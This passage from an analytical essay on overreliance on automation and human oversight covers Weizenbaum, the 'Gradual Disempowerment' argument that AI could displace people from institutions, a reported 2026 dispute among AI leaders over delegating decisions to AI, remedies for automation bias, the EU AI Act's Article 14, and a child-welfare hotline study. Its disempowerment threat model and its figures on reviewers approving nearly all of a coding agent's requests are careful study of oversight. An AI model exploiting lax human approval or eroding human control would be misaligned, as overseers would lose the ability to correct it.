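
Weizenbaum also argued that computers had let institutions avoid changing. He rejected the idea that computers had arrived just in time to save institutions that were becoming too complex to run. Without computers, he suggested, the United States might have handed welfare to neighbourhoods, or replaced much of it with a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes automatically. On this view, a society that automates a task can lose both the old way of doing it and alternatives it never developed.

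Norsk Hydro's experience partly supports Weizenbaum's argument. The company had built its order handling around computers and removed manual controls from its machines, so losing the computers cost it tens of millions of dollars. But it survived, and its other business areas stayed close to normal. AccComp also recovered after removing a program that its accountants couldn't work without. England's grading model was easy to withdraw because nothing had yet been built around it, as his argument would predict.

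However, these organisations never tried to give up computers. AccComp replaced its program with another accounting system and Excel. Hydro worked on paper, but only until it could rebuild its network. Both could do without a particular system for a while, or replace it with another, but that doesn't mean they could do without any such system for good. Weizenbaum's claim seems too strong for individual programs but about right for computers as a whole.

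He also worried that teams of programmers build large systems over many years and then move on, leaving programs that nobody fully understands. AccComp's accountants didn't know that their program made the allocations, but its supplier did, and could explain them. Knight Capital's staff were in a worse position when an old function they had forgotten began sending orders to the market. If nobody knows everything a system does, an organisation can't fully list the tasks it will have to take over when the system is gone.

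### Gradual disempowerment

Weizenbaum wrote about computers that people had built institutions around. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take over the people's part in those institutions as well. They don't assume that an AI seizes power or even wants it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
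2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and states to make the substitution, because those that refuse will fall behind.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well, and votes, laws and consumer choices won't be enough to prevent this.
5. Losses in one area will make it harder to resist in others, until people can't recover their influence.

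A government that gets most of its income from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue.

The claim about competition fits some of what people at AccComp said. The vice president called automation "the name of the game today", and the accounting manager told the researchers that profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for manual work. The manager said this while his team was relearning how to do the work by hand. He valued their new knowledge but still thought the business had to automate.

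The Commonwealth Bank case seems to point the other way, since the bank tried to replace people with a voice bot and had to back down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect market forces to work like this more generally, because AI that people don't control properly will make too many mistakes to be good business. This reply is reasonable as long as the AI is worse than the people it replaces. But the bank said that it still needed the 45 roles, not that it would keep people on principle. A better voice bot would remove that reason, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about AI that does the work better than people.

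The claim that votes and laws won't be enough is harder to reconcile with the cases, because people can evidently influence institutions in ways that don't depend on their labour. In August 2020, students in Britain got the grading model withdrawn in four days, even though they weren't doing any work that the government needed. Courts, protesters and journalists helped to end many of the systems that Redden and colleagues list.

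How fast they succeed varies widely, though. The people who received wrong robodebt demands, many of them poor, waited years for a result. Institutions may respond faster to people with more influence, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. But the exam results also reached everyone on the same day, whereas the debt letters arrived one at a time, which made it harder for people to see that they had a common problem.

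These cases can't show whether the loss of influence would be permanent. Each organisation got help from consultants, retired workers, teachers, or employees who hadn't left yet, all of whom still had the skills. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which AI has replaced people almost everywhere at about the same time, so an organisation that wanted to go back would have nobody to ask for help. These organisations' recovery is therefore weak evidence that a whole society could recover.

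Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a 2025 comment on the paper. He doubts that this kind of failure is plausible if developers learn, at little extra cost, to make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them that they were losing influence and to help them keep it. The objection is weaker for people who neither own a share of the economy nor have a secure vote, because good advice doesn't give them any power to act on it. Good advice also doesn't remove the competition between companies. Two companies might know that both would be better off keeping human managers, and each still replace them for fear that the other would do so first. To prevent this, they would need an agreement that both could enforce.

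In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) answers his critics by complaining that people often move the difficult part of the problem somewhere else. For instance, they accept that markets may stop serving people but assume that governments will step in. The complaint is fair when a reply never explains why governments would still want to step in. But the gradual disempowerment argument has a similar gap, because it needs markets, governments and culture all to fail people, and evidence that one of them might fail doesn't show that all three will.

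### The dispute of November 2026

Weizenbaum and Kulveit both describe people losing control without choosing to. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever choose to hand decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person).

*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give AI systems the power to make decisions, and in many cases should. It also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

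Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will "absurd", Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that an AI governing society is quite different from one completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

All three companies sell AI that does work people used to do, so each has a commercial reason to reassure the public. Their leaders' statements about keeping people in charge are also poor evidence of how much their customers will delegate.

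Amodei's distinction is sound for his own example, because someone in a self-driving car chooses where to go and can take a train if the car seems unsafe. The distinction is harder to apply to some of the systems that governments have withdrawn. England's model completed the task of estimating grades, but those grades affected which students could go on to the next stage of their education. Robodebt also completed a task, and it put people into debt. Elected governments were in charge throughout in both cases. A system can therefore do much of what people mean by governing while officially only completing tasks.

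Delegation can also become permanent when the system has no governing role. Suppose a city lets self-driving cars take over gradually, until few residents can drive, the bus company has closed and manufacturers have stopped fitting steering wheels. Residents still choose their destinations, and the council can still vote to ban the cars, but a ban would leave people unable to get to work. The council would therefore probably keep the cars even if they became less safe. To find out whether the city still had a real choice, the council could ask what would replace the cars, who would operate the replacement and how soon it could start.

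## What reduces overreliance and keeps people able to take over

People have to take precautions against overreliance on ordinary days, when the system is usually right and the precautions seem to waste time. Similarly, a council that wanted to keep the option of banning self-driving cars would have to act while the cars still worked well, for example by paying for bus routes that few people used.

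The table groups the main remedies by what they help people do.

| Aim | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject wrong advice | Decide before seeing the advice | Experiments found less overreliance | Time; people dislike it |
| | Show how uncertain the system is | Mixed | Useless if the system misjudges its own errors |
| | Get a second opinion | Experiments found less overreliance | People reject more correct advice |
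| | Explain the advice | Helps if it exposes errors | Can make wrong advice more convincing |
| Keep watching | Give the task back for a while | An experiment found better monitoring | Interrupts other work |
| | Let people experience failures in training | A small experiment found more checking | Training time |
| | Plant errors in real work | Measures vigilance; less clear that it improves it | A planted error could cause harm |
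| | Ask for fewer, weightier approvals | Proposal | Some harmful actions get no human check |
| Stay able to do the work | Practise without the system | Mostly rules and proposals | Loses the system's help for that time |
| | Rehearse outages | Proposal | Slower work during the drill |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Their 199 participants chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

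Participants using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. If users can choose between products, many will probably avoid the one that best protects them from overreliance.

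Deciding before seeing the advice makes people look at the evidence, so it should work best against the weak kind of automation bias, where people never consult the evidence. It helps less when people form a view and then abandon it after seeing the advice. The 28 pathology experts who estimated tumour cells all made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and the advice still made 38 of their estimates worse.

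Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools for these people that add what they call epistemic friction. A *reflection machine* prompts users to reconsider a decision, for instance by asking what supports it. A *defeater* gives them a reason to doubt the recommendation. The loan officer who is about to accept a high-risk rating might see a note that the system has little data on people with irregular incomes. This seems more promising than a general reminder to be careful, because the officer learns what might be wrong in this case. But whoever writes the note has to know the system's weaknesses.

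Deciding first also takes away much of the time an aid saves. Suppose a doctor reads 60 X-rays a day, and giving an answer before seeing the AI's adds one minute to each, or an hour a day. If the software required a first answer on only a random tenth of the X-rays, it would add six minutes. The other 54 X-rays would lack this protection against overreliance, but the hospital would have a continuous record of how well the doctor reads without help.

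### Showing uncertainty and getting a second opinion

In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and displays of the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. Each entry rests on only one to three studies, so the list is a weak reason to give up on uncertainty displays. In the experiment by Kim and others on medical questions, people got more answers right when a language model's answers expressed uncertainty.

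Showing how uncertain an AI is about each recommendation can help people decide which ones to check. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a clerk has time to check 20. If the clerk picks 20 at random, they will include two of the wrong ones on average. If the AI marks 20 as uncertain and eight of those are wrong, the clerk can check the marked ones and find all eight. But if the AI puts "90% confident" on all 100, the figure is correct on average and doesn't help the clerk choose.

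A second opinion works in a similar way, because people can use disagreements to find the cases that need attention. Suppose two AI systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the questions, including 90% of those the first system gets wrong. If the second system also makes half of the first system's errors, they disagree on only 10% of the questions, including only half of those the first system gets wrong. Two systems trained on similar data could easily share that many errors.

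Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected correct ones more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for a colleague's opinion, overreliance sometimes fell without this side effect. However, this depends on people knowing when they need help, which is often difficult.

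### When an explanation helps

Explanations meant to help people judge a recommendation can also make a wrong one more convincing. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 200 online participants to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. The participants received advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be wrong half the time, and 102 of them also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer.

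Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer about 0.6 times. The published figures imply an average of about 1.14 switches from correct to wrong per person with explanations and 0.85 without. This difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

In the researchers' main finding, people who thought the AI was more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible for the result. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and assign it more responsibility, and both of these went with more harmful switches. In their statistical model, the harmful effects (0.43) outweighed the helpful one (−0.26).

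This supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that an explanation can reassure people without helping them. The researchers assigned explanations at random but couldn't assign trust or a sense of responsibility. Participants rated both after finishing the tasks, so some may have held the AI responsible because they had already followed it so often.

An explanation is most likely to help when it makes an error easier to spot. Under the checking rule, it has to reduce the effort of a check or raise the chance that the check catches the mistake. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments did this, because anyone could see when a path went through a wall. The explanations in the car experiment probably didn't, because someone who doesn't know how much mileage lowers a car's price can't tell whether the AI has given mileage the right weight.

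If the software at UCSF had explained the 39 pills by showing a dose per kilogram multiplied by the boy's weight, a nurse who knew the usual dose per kilogram could have found the mistake in seconds. An explanation that said only that the boy's weight and diagnosis had influenced the dose would have sounded just as reasonable for one pill as for 39.

The results Raees and Papangelis collected fit this account. Deductive explanations, which derive an answer from stated rules, improved appropriate reliance in the one study they list. Explanations that gave similar examples or pointed to influential features had no effect. Raees and Papangelis also note that an explanation can be wrong when the advice is right. A careful reader who finds the flaw might reject a correct recommendation.

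### Keeping supervisors alert

People who supervise a running system need a reason to keep watching it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether temporarily giving the task back to people would improve their monitoring. In three 30-minute sessions, participants flew a simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment while an automatic routine monitored the engines. Halfway through, one group had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. For the remaining participants, the automation ran throughout.

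Everyone was poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken the task back noticed significantly more of them. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often a control room would need to repeat the exercise. It also doesn't explain why the exercise worked. Doing the task may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or the change may have made them more alert.

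Giving the task back only to people who monitor poorly would interrupt fewer people. But an employer can't easily tell who monitors poorly, because nobody has a list of the failures a supervisor missed. The researchers had one because they had created the failures themselves.

Employers can also deliberately expose people to automation failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though the researchers cautioned that such training might not fully prevent complacency. Experiencing a failure may teach people more than hearing about one. Wrong recommendations still misled the physicians in the ChatGPT trial, despite their 20 hours of training.

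An employer can also plant errors in real work. At many airports, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then shows the screener a message that the weapon wasn't real. This gives screeners something to find and shows how often they find it.

The same method can also estimate how many real errors people miss. Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong recommendations over a year and its doctors catch 30 of them, or 60%. If they also catch 12 real errors, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which the doctors missed about eight. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If a doctor accepts a planted error, the hospital has to stop it before it reaches a patient. Planting too many errors may also lead doctors to think the system is worse than it is and start rejecting good advice.

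Approval prompts need a different remedy, because people already see so many. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accepted 97% of its prompts, and testers blocked only about 14% of dangerous commands. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times a week, and five of the requests are harmful. At the testers' rate, a reviewer would block an average of 0.7 of the five. If the agent asked only about its 25 riskiest actions, it might take one of the harmful actions without asking. The reviewer would still block more harmful actions overall by catching more than 17.5% of the other four. That seems likely for someone who sees five requests a day instead of 100, but it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

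### Practising without the system

A supervisor can be attentive and still be unable to do the work. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines in a safety alert that errors in manual flying had increased, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when the workload was low. The alert is advice, but US regulations require airline pilots to practise some emergencies by hand in a simulator, including the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which began the Air France accident.

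Such guidance is sensible, but it may concentrate on the wrong skill. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could mostly still fly by hand, but struggled to navigate without the flight computer and to recognise failed instruments. A pilot could follow the guidance for years by manually flying routes that the computer had worked out, without practising either of these skills. It would help more if pilots sometimes worked out their own route and position, probably in a simulator.

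In medicine, most practice requirements are still proposals or the policy of a single hospital. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," said Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, as quoted by Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

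The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to perform a task without AI before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This addresses the failure to learn a skill in the first place, which Natali (2025) calls "upskilling inhibition". It doesn't address deskilling unless the hospital tests staff again later.

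Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) proposes regular training in making clinical decisions without AI. A hospital could also schedule days on which doctors work without it. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already had such days, and if the software caused the fall in their detection rate, those days weren't enough to prevent it.

Days without AI can also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they did 1,000 colonoscopies a year and left the software off for a tenth of them, they would find polyps in about eight fewer patients. A better arrangement is possible with X-rays, where the doctor can read the image alone and commit to an answer before the software points out anything the doctor missed. This takes some more time, but it gives the doctor practice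 while the patient still benefits from the software.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, is less worried about lost skills. At the conference Tanner reports on, he said he had once feared that surgeons who trained with cameras and robots wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to, because the technology can now handle many of those complications.

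His example shows that a skill can become unnecessary, but it doesn't justify giving up practice early. The old skill was useful until the technology improved, and surgeons couldn't know when that would happen. He says the technology handles many of the complications, so some patients may still need a surgeon who can operate the old way. A hospital can prepare by keeping a few such surgeons in practice, which is much cheaper than training everyone.

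### Rehearsing an outage

Individual skill isn't enough if the organisation has no procedures or data for working without the system. In *Potential downsides of healthcare's growing dependence on AI*, Perez points out that every American hospital has backup generators and an emergency plan for power cuts, and proposes that hospitals also plan to operate without AI.

A plan that nobody has tried can leave out necessary steps. The accounting firm AccComp would have found it hard to write a complete plan for working without its fixed-asset program, because nobody there knew that the program allocated the depreciation differences. If the accountants had prepared one client's reports by hand while the program was still running, they could have compared the two sets and found the missing amounts. This would have taken some staff time, but they could have used the program's reports to correct their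 mistakes before the client saw them.

A drill has to last long enough to include the work that might go wrong. A hospital that switches off its diagnostic software for an hour will learn whether doctors can read an urgent scan without it, but not whether they can keep up after a week or whether the monthly reports depend on it. Norsk Hydro had to work without most of its computers for six to eight weeks. No company would rehearse that in full, but a plant could try to fill one day's orders from paper and find out which machines nobody can run by hand.

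### What the EU's AI Act requires

Companies have little reason to pay for these precautions when most of the harm falls on other people, so some governments have made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants or people who want credit. The text published by the European Commission requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and override or stop it.

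The measures must suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

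The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because only an employer can give staff the time to use the override button a provider builds, and refrain from punishing them when they use it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only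 one, on quality management.

Medical software may end up under different rules. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's Council, the amending law lets the EU limit the AI Act's application where other laws, such as those on medical devices, have similar requirements for AI.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks like the weakest part of Article 14. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is a challenge to enforce. Awareness helps in some cases. People choosing job candidates checked an AI dashboard more when they knew about its potential errors. But a provider could comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, and a clerk with two minutes for each case may know about automation bias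 and still have no time to check.

### Whether people can do what oversight rules ask

A more basic objection is that such rules may require something people can't do. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on public-sector algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows government agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

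Green argues that human oversight policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because they assume people can reliably perform oversight that most research suggests they can't. The policies give the public a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame frontline workers. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 50 families and caseworkers approve 45 of the refusals. The agency can say that a person made every decision, even if it gave caseworkers two minutes per family and never checked whether anyone could find the errors in that time.

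Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should have to review and approve this justification before the agency can use the algorithm. Some algorithms would fail this test even with good oversight, for example because they violate fundamental rights. Green doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms altogether or let them decide alone.

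One reply to Green is that regulators can test whether oversight works rather than assume an answer, but Green's own proposal already includes such testing. An agency could give caseworkers realistic cases, including some with known errors in the algorithm's output, and compare their final decisions with the algorithm's. It would have to count the correct outputs they reject as well as the errors they catch.

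Suppose the algorithm is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. If caseworkers correct 30 of these errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 correct decisions, they fix 30 cases and spoil 19. If they wrongly overturn 4%, they spoil 38, and the agency would make fewer mistakes without their review. A test that measured only the share of errors they caught would give a score of 60% in both cases.

Failing the test wouldn't always be a reason to reject the algorithm. If caseworkers working alone get 120 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the algorithm makes fewer mistakes even without effective oversight. But the agency would have to defend the algorithm on its own accuracy and fairness, and couldn't point to the caseworkers as a safeguard. A test before deployment can't show whether caseworkers will still be checking two years later, so the agency would have to repeat it, perhaps with planted errors.

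### When child-welfare workers overrode wrong scores

People in at least one public service resisted an algorithm's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, these workers have used a tool that estimates the risk to each child from government records and shows a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

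The county later discovered a fault that made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family's history could be missing from the tool's calculation. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers might have disagreed with the wrong scores more often than with the right ones without noticing any errors, just by ignoring the tool and deciding for themselves. But the researchers also found that workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it altogether.

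The study has other limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would respond to large errors. The recalculated score is the estimate the tool was meant to produce and doesn't prove what would have happened to the child. Workers are also supposed to consider things the score leaves out, such as what the caller said, so an override can be right even when the score is correct.

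The result still matters because, unlike most experiments on overreliance, the study examined real decisions by people who did the job every day. It weakens any claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but Green claims only that they can't do so reliably. The result is easier to reconcile with Green's claim given that the workers didn't depend on the tool alone. They heard about the allegation from the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, emphasises that workers had access to the correct information when the tool miscalculated it.

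The officers of the *Royal Majesty* also had a second source, the Loran-C receiver, but didn't compare it properly with the GPS. The hotline workers used theirs routinely, because they had to consider the call and the records before deciding anything. An agency that wants effective oversight could therefore start by giving overseers information that doesn't come from the algorithm and designing the job so that they have to use it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output, but doesn't expressly require that they have independent information to compare it with.
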